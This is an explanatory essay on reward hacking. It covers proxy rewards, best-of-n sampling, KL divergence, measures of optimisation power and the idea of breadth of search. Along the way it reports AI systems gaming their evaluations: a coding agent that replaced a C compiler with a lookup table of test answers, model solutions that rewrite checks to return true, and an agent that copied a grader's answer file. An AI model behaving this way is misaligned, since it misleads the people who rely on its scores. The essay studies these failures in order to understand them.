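# Breadth of search and the risk of reward hacking

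## Proxy rewards and the idea of optimisation as search

Reward hacking happens when a system earns a high score by exploiting errors in the scoring instead of doing what its designers wanted. It is a persistent problem in machine learning because what designers want (a correct program, sound medical advice, a clean house) is usually hard to measure, so they optimise something measurable instead. The problem is older than machine learning. According to Goodhart's law, an adage that goes back to the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective, and a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

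A common explanation of reward hacking treats optimisation as search. The system looks through many possible behaviours and keeps whichever scores best, so the further it looks, the more chances it has to find a flaw in the score. A single program can illustrate most of the terms needed to judge this explanation.

### A compiler that compiles nothing

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents (language models that write, run and revise code over many steps) on 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. For each task, the agent gets a written specification and a set of visible tests, and it keeps revising its program to pass more of them. A second, hidden set of tests combines features that the visible tests check one at a time. The hidden tests add no requirements beyond the specification, so a program that meets the specification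 should pass both sets.

One of the tasks was to write a C compiler. Partway through one run, the agent produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. For another program in the same run, the agent put the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored the results in a table of 2,900 lines. This program looked up each input in the table and emitted code that printed the stored answer. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The run's search procedure compared the visible scores and kept the lookup program.

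Each program in that run is a candidate behaviour, one option that the system could produce or adopt. A candidate can be as small as a one-line answer or as large as a plan or a whole way of acting. The proxy reward is the measurable score that the procedure optimises, in this case the share of visible tests passed. The true reward is how well the candidate meets the designer's intention, in this case whether the program compiles C.

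The hidden tests are not the true reward either. They are a finite list, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a program could pass them all and still be wrong. They are a better proxy because the agent never saw them and so could not fit its program to them. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a toy task whose true reward is exact and easy to compute. The model must combine some given numbers, using each once, into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. It writes the expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file reports success, and the true reward is 1 if the expression equals the original target. The model can edit both files, so it can also earn the proxy reward by changing the target to something easy or by rewriting the test so that it always passes. Outside toy tasks like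 this one, the true reward is often impractical to compute, and sometimes nobody knows how to compute it.

Candidates come from a policy, which is a rule, possibly a random one, for what to do in each situation. For a language model, the policy is the probability of each possible response to a given prompt. The base policy is the policy before any optimisation against the proxy, though it may already have been trained in other ways. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) started from GPT-3 models that had already learned from human demonstrations of good answers. So a base policy has habits, some of them bad, before the proxy influences it.

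### Where the scores come from, and two ways of using them

Developers can score code by running tests, and much of mathematics by checking for an exact answer. Most other work needs a scorer that can interpret the response, such as a reward model. To build one, developers ask people which of two responses they prefer, over many pairs, and train a model to predict those preferences. The trained model then gives a number to any new response. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as compression, because many considerations have to fit into a single number. Features that merely accompanied approval in the training data, such as an authoritative tone or neat formatting, can then raise the score by themselves.

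The other option is an LLM judge, a general-purpose language model instructed to grade responses by comparing them with a reference answer or by applying a rubric (a list of criteria). A judge can be used without collecting new human comparisons, but it can make obvious errors. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studies judges that sometimes accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as the correct answer to a mathematics problem. Automatic tests can also miss errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) points out that code can pass every available test and still fail on inputs that the tests leave out.

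Given such a scorer, nearly all the experiments use two procedures. The simpler one is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the base policy, scores each one with the proxy, and returns the one with the highest score. The model doesn't change. When n is 1, there is no selection, and the user gets whatever the base policy produces.

Unlike best-of-n, reinforcement learning changes the model. In each step, the policy produces a batch of responses, the proxy scores them, and the training algorithm makes responses like the high-scoring ones more probable and responses like the low-scoring ones less so. The next step samples from the adjusted policy, so the changes accumulate, and a long training run can make responses common that the base policy would hardly ever have given. Best-of-n can only choose among draws from the base policy, and Gao and colleagues describe it as searching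 very locally around its starting point. However, Lyu and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can reinforce a pattern only if the policy samples it and the judge rewards it.

### Reward hacking and overoptimisation

Definitions of reward hacking differ slightly. Khalifa and colleagues define it by the outcome, in which the proxy indicates success but the task remains unsolved. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, defines it by how the system obtained the score. In one of Thaman's examples, an agent has to extract certain identifiers from a large log file, but instead finds a file of the grader's precomputed answers and copies them. The output is correct, but Thaman still records an exploit. Thaman also uses "specification gaming" as a wider term for satisfying the letter of any objective while missing its point, whereas Wang and colleagues list it among the synonyms and close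 relatives of reward hacking. In all these usages, the system gains proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of doing what the designer intended.

None of this requires the system to be scheming. On a database task in *SpecBench*, agents wrote separate pieces of code for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering them. Each piece passed its own visible tests, but a query that needed all of them together failed. One such program scored 100% on the visible tests and 35% on the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the difference as reward hacking, but say the agent was not hacking deliberately. One could reasonably call it unfinished work instead. Either way, a procedure that selects on visible tests gives the broken database the same score as a working one.

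Not every flaw in a proxy can be exploited. Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable when it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. They imagine a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, and the owner would rank them the other way round. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen produces no such reversal between sets of clean rooms. Whenever it ranks one set strictly above another, the owner is at least as happy with the higher-ranked set. If all randomised policies are allowed, however, almost every proxy is hackable.

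Overoptimisation, by contrast, describes how rewards change as optimisation continues, rather than a single behaviour. Gao and colleagues use the word for optimising so hard against a learned scorer that performance on the true objective gets worse. Typically, the proxy and true rewards rise together at first, and overoptimisation begins when the true reward starts to fall while the proxy keeps rising.

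To make training data for smaller models, Khalifa and colleagues collected about 16,000 solutions to their number puzzle from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and kept the ones that passed the tests. About 1.2% of those they kept were hacks, such as solutions that rewrote the check to return "true". The researchers had not yet run any reinforcement learning on the puzzle. The hacks were already part of o4-mini's ordinary output, and each sample had a small chance of containing one.

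Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) give an example of this path in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical questions, using a fairly weak LLM judge to check its answers against a rubric. The judge's scores rose until the end of training or very near it. On HealthBench, a separate benchmark of medical answers, the model improved up to step 200 and then declined, losing a quarter of its gains by step 450. Stopping at step 200 would have produced a better model with a lower proxy reward.

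As a proxy reward is optimised, the true reward can rise, fall, or rise and then fall. Moya and colleagues ran a small simulation that varied only the starting policy and kept the verifier fixed. When half of the responses that the verifier accepted at the start were wrong, correctness fell throughout the recorded training. When the share was 30%, correctness rose and then fell. When it was 10%, correctness improved along with the verifier's reward, even though exploits were available throughout. The true reward can also fall without first rising in best-of-n. In a frying-pan placement task from *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026), choosing among more candidate actions raised the predicted reward and lowered the actual one, and the robot almost never completed the task at any n. The absence of a peak in the true reward is therefore not evidence that the optimisation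 was harmless.

### The claim about wide search

Optimisation can be described as search whenever there is a supply of candidates, a score, and a rule that favours high scores. Best-of-n fits this description exactly. So does the procedure behind the compiler run, which arranges whole programs in a tree with the starter code as the root. At each step, the procedure picks a promising program and asks the agent for a revised version, which becomes a new branch. Reinforcement learning fits more loosely, since it doesn't choose from a set of finished policies. But Skalse and colleagues describe it too as a search process that yields a sequence of candidate policies and tends to move towards higher proxy reward, though they do not assume that it ever reaches the best policy.

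Viewing optimisation as search suggests that the more widely a system searches, the more likely it is to end on a behaviour that exploits the proxy.

It is easy to see why people think a wider search increases the risk of reward hacking. Adding candidates to a pool can never lower the highest proxy score in it, so a wider search puts more and more weight on whatever the proxy scores highest. Exploits are often strange, so a search that considers only ordinary solutions may never find one. For example, few programmers asked for a compiler would think of submitting a table of answers. Exploits can also achieve a high score with less effort than doing the task properly, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason why strong search pressure pushes policies into a proxy's blind spots. And designers mostly check a proxy against the sort of behaviour they have already seen, so its errors on unfamiliar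 behaviour remain undiscovered until a search reaches them.

The compiler run seems to support this, but it can also support the opposite conclusion. The table won because it scored 97%, while the best genuine attempt scored 53%. If the search had gone on to find a real compiler that passed every visible test, the same rule would have selected that compiler instead. Zhao and colleagues say that longer searches in general give an agent more opportunities to improve a genuine program as well as to find a hack. The o4-mini solutions are a different problem for the claim, because the exploit in them needed hardly any search.

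That leaves three questions open. The first is what "widely" means. It might refer to the number of candidates a system examines, to how different they are from one another, or to the whole range of behaviours the system could produce, and all of these differ from how strongly it favours the top scorer. The second is whether a wider search makes an exploit more likely to score highest. A wider search may well be likelier to include an exploit, but the exploit must also outscore every honest candidate that the wider search brings in, and whether it does depends on the proxy and on the supply of candidates. The third question, which is empirical, is what happens to the true reward when experimenters widen the search and leave the scorer unchanged.

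## Measuring how strongly a system optimises

The number of candidate behaviours a system examines is a poor guide to how strongly it optimises, because a system can examine thousands and pick one almost at random, or examine four and always take the top scorer. Two common measures instead compare the system's result with what would have turned up without optimisation, and express the difference as the logarithm of a probability.

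### Bits of optimisation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, proposed the simpler measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from worst to best and a way of weighing them, which can be counting if the set is finite. To score an outcome, one counts the outcomes that are at least as good and divides by the total number. The optimisation power in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of this share.

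*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved (that outcome itself and the best one), a share of 1/4, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits and the worst would score 0. Each extra bit halves the number of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved.

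Yudkowsky takes the logarithm because the shares soon become tiny. Someone shuffling a book's letters at random would need far more than a trillion tries to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. The logarithm converts even a share of one in a trillion to only about 40 bits.

Plain counting treats all outcomes as equally likely. A more useful version weights them by a default distribution, which gives each outcome's probability if no optimiser were at work. A score of 2 bits then means that an outcome at least this good would occur by chance one time in four. For a language model, the natural default is the base policy, and the proxy reward can be used to rank responses. If only 1% of the base policy's responses score at least as high as a given response, that response reflects 6.6 bits of optimisation.

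### From one outcome to a whole policy

Yudkowsky's measure scores one outcome at a time, but training produces a new policy, which can give many different responses. Researchers usually measure the change with the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence). For an optimised policy $q$ and a base policy $p$, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\ln\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\right].$$

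The divergence can be estimated by drawing many responses $y$ from the optimised policy, dividing each one's new probability by its old one, taking the logarithm, and averaging the results. If the two policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and the divergence is zero. If the optimised policy's responses are all 100 times as probable as they used to be, the divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. A nat is the unit used with natural logarithms and equals about 1.44 bits.

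A simple kind of filtering connects the two measures. Suppose someone draws responses from the base policy until one falls in some set $S$, and keeps it. This rules out responses outside $S$ without changing the relative odds of those inside, so it multiplies the probability of each response in $S$ by $1/P(S)$, where $P(S)$ is the probability that a single draw from the base policy lands in $S$. Every ratio in the formula is therefore $1/P(S)$, and the divergence is exactly $-\ln P(S)$.

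Now let $S$ contain every response that scores at least as high as some response $x$. Then $P(S)$ is the default probability of doing at least as well as $x$, and the KL divergence of the filtered policy equals Yudkowsky's score for $x$, in nats instead of bits. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's Law* (Hilton and Gao, 2022) uses the filtering case to illustrate its claim that KL measures "how much optimization we have done". *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves the identity for filtering by a reward threshold and adds that finding a response that passes takes $1/P(S)$ draws on average. If one response in a thousand passes the filter, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats and finding one takes about a thousand draws.

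KL is also a useful measure of optimisation because it limits how much reward any method can gain. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studies a model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the base policy picks responses without regard to reward. It proves that a policy within $K$ nats of the base policy can raise the average reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The limit is therefore two standard deviations at 2 nats, and doubling it takes 8 nats. A policy can also move away from the base policy without gaining any reward, and in the same model the amount of human preference data sets a second limit that more KL cannot raise.

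### The KL divergence of best-of-n

For best-of-n sampling, a short calculation gives the divergence. Replace each response by its rank $u$, the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower. If there are no ties and no single response has a noticeable probability, a draw from the base policy is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1. The best of $n$ draws has a rank below $u$ only if all $n$ draws do, which happens with probability $u^n$. Its probability density at rank $u$ is therefore $nu^{n-1}$, compared with 1 for a single draw. Putting that ratio into the formula for KL gives

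$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step works because the average of $\ln u$ for the best of $n$ draws is $-1/n$.

For large n, best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence from the original distribution of about ln n − 1 nats. Keeping only the top 1/n of responses gives ln n nats. The divergence is smaller for best-of-n because the best of n draws often falls a little outside the top 1/n.

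| Samples per prompt (n) | KL divergence in nats | KL divergence in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 8.5 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 14.4 |

In best-of-n sampling, KL divergence grows only logarithmically with the number of samples. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes 60 times the work and adds about 4 nats, and reaching 20 nats would take more than a billion samples per prompt. For this reason, OpenAI considers best-of-n suitable only for small amounts of optimisation and uses reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

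For years, papers, including one by Gao and colleagues, treated the formula as always exact. Beirami and colleagues show that it is in general only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Best-of-n returns the better output with probability $1-1/2^n$. That probability can be at most double the original 1/2, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

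The formula overstates the divergence when the same response appears more than once among the n draws, because duplicates add no new options to choose from. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, so the formula is nearly exact when $n^2\delta$ is far below 1. This is plausible for long answers whose exact wording hardly ever recurs, but the formula can fail at small n for short factual questions. Beirami and colleagues tested the prompt "What is the capital of France?" on Gemma 9B, a Google model, and found that the formula was already too high at around n = 20.

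Another of their examples has five possible outputs. The highest-scoring one has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, best-of-n soon settles on the best of the four common outputs. The divergence stays near 1.4 nats until n reaches a few hundred, then climbs towards 9.2 nats once n is large enough to find the rare output. If the rare output were an exploit, a researcher who watched only the divergence could easily mistake the plateau for the end of the process.

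### Pressure, power and budgets

Papers on overoptimisation use several terms for the strength of optimisation and often leave them undefined. Gao and colleagues write of "applying optimization pressure against a model of a reward signal", and their examples include beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the most promising. "Pressure" here covers any procedure that favours high scores, and it has no unit. The paper also uses the term "optimization power". When the proxy is noisy, part of this power improves the true reward and the rest "will go to selecting for noise".

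Gao and colleagues quantify optimisation using KL, which they describe as "a resource to be spent". This is the idea behind the phrase "KL budget". Aouad and colleagues make it precise by having their aligned policy maximise the proxy reward while keeping its KL divergence from the base policy, averaged over prompts, to at most K. They call what this budget measures "optimization effort", and also say that K "constrains optimization pressure". Other authors use "budget" more loosely, for however much KL a run has used when they measure it.

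In ordinary speech, however, effort means work done, which KL doesn't measure. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* suggests keeping "power" for the effect observable from outside, and "effort" or "pressure" for the work of a particular search, such as the number of training rounds multiplied by the resources each one uses. The choice matters for the claim about wide search, because best-of-60,000 applies 60 times as much pressure as best-of-1,000 if pressure means work, but only about 1.7 times as much if it means KL. A claim that reward hacking gets worse with "more optimisation pressure" is hard to test unless we know which meaning is intended.

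### The choice of base distribution

Both measures depend on the base distribution, so a different choice can change the score even if the system stays the same. The discussion under *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes the example of a robot that tidies a room. Its owner thinks the room would have a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, so the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. If the owner had a housemate who tidied up half the time, the same robot would score 1 bit for the same work.

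Some readers of the post thought this was a serious defect. They argued that probabilities describe what an observer knows, whereas the strength of an optimiser should be a fact about the optimiser. Someone who understood the robot completely would not find a tidy room improbable. The reply was that the default describes the room without the robot, and learning more about the robot doesn't change that. One could even make the comparison by experiment, setting up the same mess twice and adding the robot only once.

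I think the reply works for the robot, but another objection is harder to meet.

A critic in the same discussion pointed out that choosing the default is most of the problem. Saying that a taco is less likely to turn up in a desert than in Berkeley requires already knowing which goals are hard to reach in each place, and that is close to what the measure was supposed to show.

Much of this difficulty disappears with language models, because the base policy is an actual model that researchers can sample from, but they still have to choose which model to use as the base. Gao and colleagues measured KL from their demonstration-trained models, and measuring it from the original GPT-3 would have given different values for the same final policies.

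The choice of base policy also affects how large the KL divergence to an exploit is. Of the number-puzzle solutions from o4-mini that the researchers kept, 1.2% were hacks. A policy that reproduced only those hacks would be just 4.4 nats from one that reproduced the whole collection. If one solution in a million had been a hack, the divergence would have been 13.8 nats. A small KL divergence is therefore weak evidence that a policy doesn't hack, since its base policy may already do so.

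### Attempts to count how much better an outcome is

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. If a system achieves the second best of three, it gets the same score whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for an amendment that uses utilities, which are numbers for how good each outcome is. This is difficult because utilities have no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change any preference, so it shouldn't change the measure either.

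The post's first amendment measures each outcome's utility relative to that of the worst outcome. It calculates what fraction of the expected utility under the default distribution comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, then converts that fraction into bits. For example, if four equally likely outcomes have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3, the best one supplies 3/6 of the total and scores 1 bit, whereas Yudkowsky's measure would give it 2 bits.

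But the score depends on the worst outcome, even if that outcome can never happen. If we add an impossible outcome of utility −1,000 to the example, the other four utilities, measured from the minimum, become 1,000, 1,001, 1,002 and 1,003. The best outcome then supplies almost exactly a quarter of the total, and its score rises to about 2 bits, nearly the same as under Yudkowsky's measure. The post says that adding a terrible outcome with zero probability can make the score arbitrarily low, but here it raises the score. The objection still holds, because an outcome that cannot happen shouldn't affect the score at all.

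The second proposal comes from John Wentworth, another writer on the forum, who showed how to convert utilities into a probability distribution so that maximising expected utility is the same as minimising a quantity in bits. According to the post, these bits are just the original utilities under another name, so doubling all the utilities doubles the supposed amount of optimisation. The post ends without a satisfactory measure.

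A commenter suggested replacing bits with the number of standard deviations by which expected utility has risen above its default value. Gao and colleagues report their results in a similar way. They shift each reward model's scores so that the base policy averages zero, and rescale the gold reward model, which stands in for the true reward in their experiments, to have a variance of 1. This gives a usable unit for what the optimisation achieved, but a strong optimiser aimed at a bad proxy can achieve very little.

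### The cost of the search

Neither measure accounts for the effort behind a result. Another commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* imagines two buttons, one that produces the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but pressing the first scores vastly more bits. Readers of Yudkowsky's original post had complained that it ignored the number of trials. He replied to a similar point that he wasn't trying to measure effort, because the effort a problem takes depends on who is searching for the solution.

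The measure gives two agents that both finish in time the same score for the same outcome, even if one did a thousand times as much work. In *How to measure optimisation power*, a forum discussion from 2012, one participant argued that the measure already accounts for resources such as computing time and memory. This is partly right if the agent has a deadline, because an agent that spends all its time calculating achieves nothing and gets a low score.

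Methods that reach the same KL divergence from a base model can require very different numbers of samples. Best-of-n takes about 60,000 samples per prompt to reach 10 nats. Sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold takes about 22,000 on average. After reinforcement learning, a policy 10 nats from its base needs only one sample per prompt, because the developer did the search during training.

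Extra samples can also help in ways that KL doesn't measure. OpenAI found that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web. OpenAI suggested that this may be partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites than one.

### Equal KL under different methods

KL is least reliable for comparing different optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the true reward and to reach the point where it starts to fall. Without a KL penalty (a term subtracted from the reward for moving away from the base policy), KL in their training runs grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Doubling a run's length therefore roughly quadruples its KL, whereas doubling n in best-of-n never adds more than 0.7 nats.

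One reason is that a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward. For example, training might make a model open every answer with a greeting that the base policy used 1% of the time and that has no effect on the score. By the filtering identity, this habit alone adds 4.6 nats of KL, as much as best-of-270, without raising the proxy reward. Conversely, Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

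Best-of-n wastes very little KL. Beirami and colleagues compared it with the policies that achieve the highest possible win rate for a given KL, and in their worked examples it came close to that optimum. The win rate is how often a response outscores a fresh one from the base policy. So, as OpenAI puts it, "not all nats are equal." If a reinforcement-learning run and a best-of-n run both measure 6 nats, the best-of-n run has probably put more of its KL into raising the proxy reward.

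Gao and colleagues conclude that KL works well for tracking one method as it optimises harder, but shouldn't be used to compare methods. They consider the proxy reward as an alternative, since best-of-n and reinforcement learning both optimise for it. The two methods look much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though some differences remain. A weakness of this measure is that exploits can raise the proxy reward as much as honest work can, so the lookup-table compiler counts as no less optimised than a genuine compiler with the same visible score.

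## What "breadth of search" can mean

Two searches can have the same KL divergence from their base policy and still differ in almost everything people mean by a wide search. A proper description of a search covers what it could produce (its reach), how many candidates it examines (its sampled breadth), how much those candidates differ (their diversity), and how sharply it favours the top scorers (its selection strength).

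### Four quantities

Reach is the set of behaviours that a method could produce within its budget. The definition needs a budget because a language model normally gives some positive probability to every possible sequence of words, as Wahi (2026) notes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Without a budget, the model's reach would include every exploit that anyone could write down, although most are so improbable that they would never turn up in practice.

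Two otherwise identical coding agents differ only in reach if one has permission to edit the test file and the other doesn't. Suppose each makes 100 attempts at a task and submits the one with the highest score. If none of the 200 attempts changes the test file, the two searches look the same, but only the first agent's search could have ended in a rewritten test.

Sampled breadth is the number of candidates that the search actually examines. Suppose two copies of an agent each have a budget of 10,000 attempts, and the operator stops one of them after 100. Both started with the same reach, and both submit their best attempt. If one attempt in 10,000 exploits the tests on average, the interrupted search has about a 1% chance of finding an exploit, and the full search has a 63% chance.

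Diversity is how different the examined candidates are from one another. Ten thousand copies of one compiler with the variables renamed are less diverse than a hundred compilers built to different designs. The copies would all get the same test score, so the search could not use the score to choose between them.

A common way to measure diversity is to average the differences over all pairs of candidates. *Selection Policies for Equal-Byte Mixed-Precision Quantization of Small Language Models* (2026) does this for a search that decides how many bits to use for storing each part of a small language model. Each candidate $b_i$ is a list of $L$ such decisions, and the diversity of a population $P$ of $m$ candidates is

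$$D(P)=\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i<j}\sum_{k=1}^{L}\mathbf{1}[b_{i,k}\neq b_{j,k}].$$

The inner sum counts the decisions on which two candidates differ, and the rest of the formula averages that count over all pairs. A count like this can mislead, because the renamed compilers differ in thousands of characters but behave identically. For reward hacking, only differences that affect the proxy or true reward matter.

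Selection strength is how sharply the method favours the highest-scoring candidates among those it has examined. One common rule picks candidate $i$, which has score $s_i$, with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s_i}$. When β is 0, every candidate is equally likely to be picked. As β grows, the rule gets closer to always picking the top scorer. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering* reports a robot experiment that keeps the pool at 75 candidate actions and varies only the selection strength. At β = 0, the robot still examines 75 candidates, but this does no optimisation because the robot's actions have the same distribution as if it had drawn a single candidate.

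Selection strength depends on the spread of the scores as well as the selection rule. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent that redesigns its own search for better programs. In most runs, the agent dropped a rule that picked programs in proportion to their scores, because the scores differed little relative to their size. Under that rule, programs scoring 1,000 and 1,010 have almost equal chances of being picked, so the choice between them is close to random. When the agent concentrated on the top few programs instead, it repeatedly produced redundant attempts and had to spread its choices out again.

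This happens because, in a search with many rounds, selection in one round affects diversity in the next. In the quantisation study, all methods began with candidates that differed on an average of about 71 decisions. After 30 generations of tournament selection, which builds new candidates from the winners of small contests, the average difference was 15. Random sampling kept the difference at 70 but never improved on its best starting candidate, whereas tournament selection improved steadily. A third method kept a difference of 30 and improved only a little. The study compares whole search systems, so it can't show that selection alone caused the drop in diversity. But it does suggest that increasing selection strength in a repeated search is likely to make the pool less diverse.

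### Enlarging the set of options

The theory is clearest for reach. Skalse and colleagues define hackability relative to a set of policies, so a proxy can be hackable on one set and not on another. Adding policies to a set can introduce pairs that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, but it can't remove any such pairs already in it.

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues covers the case where the set includes all stochastic policies, which may choose their actions at random with any probabilities. On this set, a proxy is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, giving every policy the same value, or if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. Their abstract mentions only the constant case. A constant proxy is useless for optimisation, and a proxy with the same ranking is as good as the true reward. The full set therefore allows no intermediate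 proxy that leaves something out but never ranks two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

Their cleaning robot example shows why randomness makes such a difference. The proxy that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen causes no reversals as long as the robot must either clean a room or leave it. A reversal becomes possible once the robot can act at random. One policy cleans only the kitchen, which earns a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Another cleans the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise does nothing, which earns an average proxy reward of 1/3 and an average true reward of 1/2. The second policy scores higher on the proxy even though the owner prefers the first.

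The same argument works in general. If a proxy is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. A weighted coin tossed at the start can decide which of the two to follow, and the probability of following the best one can be anything from 0 to 1. Every other policy matches one of these mixtures in true reward and one in proxy reward. Cleaning only the kitchen matches the mixture with probability 1/3 in true reward and the one with probability 0 in proxy reward, so any mixture in between is worse than it under the true reward and better under the proxy. To avoid such conflicts, every policy must match the same mixture under both rewards, and then both rewards rank all policies alike.

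This argument needs a policy that can remember the coin toss. A policy that responds only to its current state chooses again at each step, so mixing "always go left" with "always go right" makes it wander up and down the corridor. Skalse and colleagues prove the theorem for these policies too, using the fact that a policy's reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Their proof works for any set that contains some policy together with all sufficiently small adjustments to it. The theorem therefore still applies when only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones, are allowed, because both of those sets meet this condition.

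Restricting the robot to a finite list of policies helps. Skalse and colleagues prove that on such a list, every true reward has at least one proxy that is informative, differs from it in ranking, and is unhackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition. If each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for example, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does, reverse that ranking, or tie them, so no proxy meets all three requirements. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a two-policy list, consisting of a reference policy and the policy that is optimal for the proxy. This rules out a reversal between those two policies but does not cover others that training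 might pass through.

The theorem concerns whether reversals exist, which is a much weaker claim than predicting that optimisation will find them. In the robot example, a policy that fully maximises the proxy always cleans the attic and the bedroom, so at least two of the three rooms get cleaned. Randomness created reversals, but only among policies that a strong optimiser would not settle on. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even if the only problem is a very good policy that has a low proxy reward and that training is unlikely to find, such as one where a dishwashing robot solves climate change.

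The definition also counts tiny reversals. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which extends the theorem to agents that plan inside a learned simulator, suggests ignoring any reversal in which either reward difference is below some tolerance. For example, a simulator might misplace at most 0.1% of the probability of what happens next, with rewards between 0 and 1 per step. If the agent looks about 10 steps ahead, the paper's bound rules out reversals of more than about 0.1, out of a maximum total reward of 10. At 100 steps, the bound rises to about 10 out of 100. These bounds hold for every set of policies, however large. An enormous reach can therefore be fairly safe if the agent plans only a short way ahead with an accurate simulator.

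### Larger models and finer controls

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt treat optimisation power as the space of policies that an agent can effectively search in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), an early experimental study of these questions. They built four simulated environments with nine flawed proxy rewards in total, and trained agents on them by reinforcement learning. They varied model size, the number of training steps, how finely the agent could control its actions, and how accurately it could observe its surroundings.

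Five of the nine proxies led to reward hacking. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than less capable ones. For four of the proxies, the true reward dropped abruptly once the model passed a certain size, so a developer who had tested only smaller models would have had little warning.

The finer controls come closest in the study to changing reach alone, because an agent that can steer in small steps can usually still steer in large ones. With finer controls, the true reward fell while the proxy reward stayed roughly flat, and the study reported no jump. This doesn't fit the usual explanation, in which a wider range of options lets the agent find an exploit with a better score. Perhaps many policies earned about the same proxy reward and the finer controls made more of the bad ones available, but the result isn't enough to confirm this.

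The jumps are more dramatic, but they are hard to attribute to any one kind of breadth. A larger network can represent more policies, which extends its reach, but it may also learn more from the same experience. Extra training steps increase the number of candidates examined and also give selection more rounds to accumulate. The study is good evidence that more capable agents can exploit a proxy that weaker agents handle safely, but weaker evidence that a wider search, in any particular sense, was the reason.

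### Larger sets and longer distances

Wahi's single-author 2026 preprint, which has no new experiments on language models, tries to establish what follows from reach alone. It uses the proxy gap, a policy's average proxy reward minus its average true reward, with both on the same scale. If one set of policies contains another, the largest gap in the bigger set is at least as large as the largest gap in the smaller set. The proof takes one line, because every policy in the smaller set is also in the bigger one.

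The result is elementary, but people often overlook its condition. Wahi points out that whether retraining a model can do everything that rewriting its prompt can do depends on the model and the training method. Even when retraining can do all of that and more, a search over the larger set may miss an exploit that a better-organised search of the smaller set finds quickly. A large gap also needn't mean reward hacking. If the proxy overrates every response by the same amount, the gap may be large, but the ranking is still correct and optimising the proxy does no harm.

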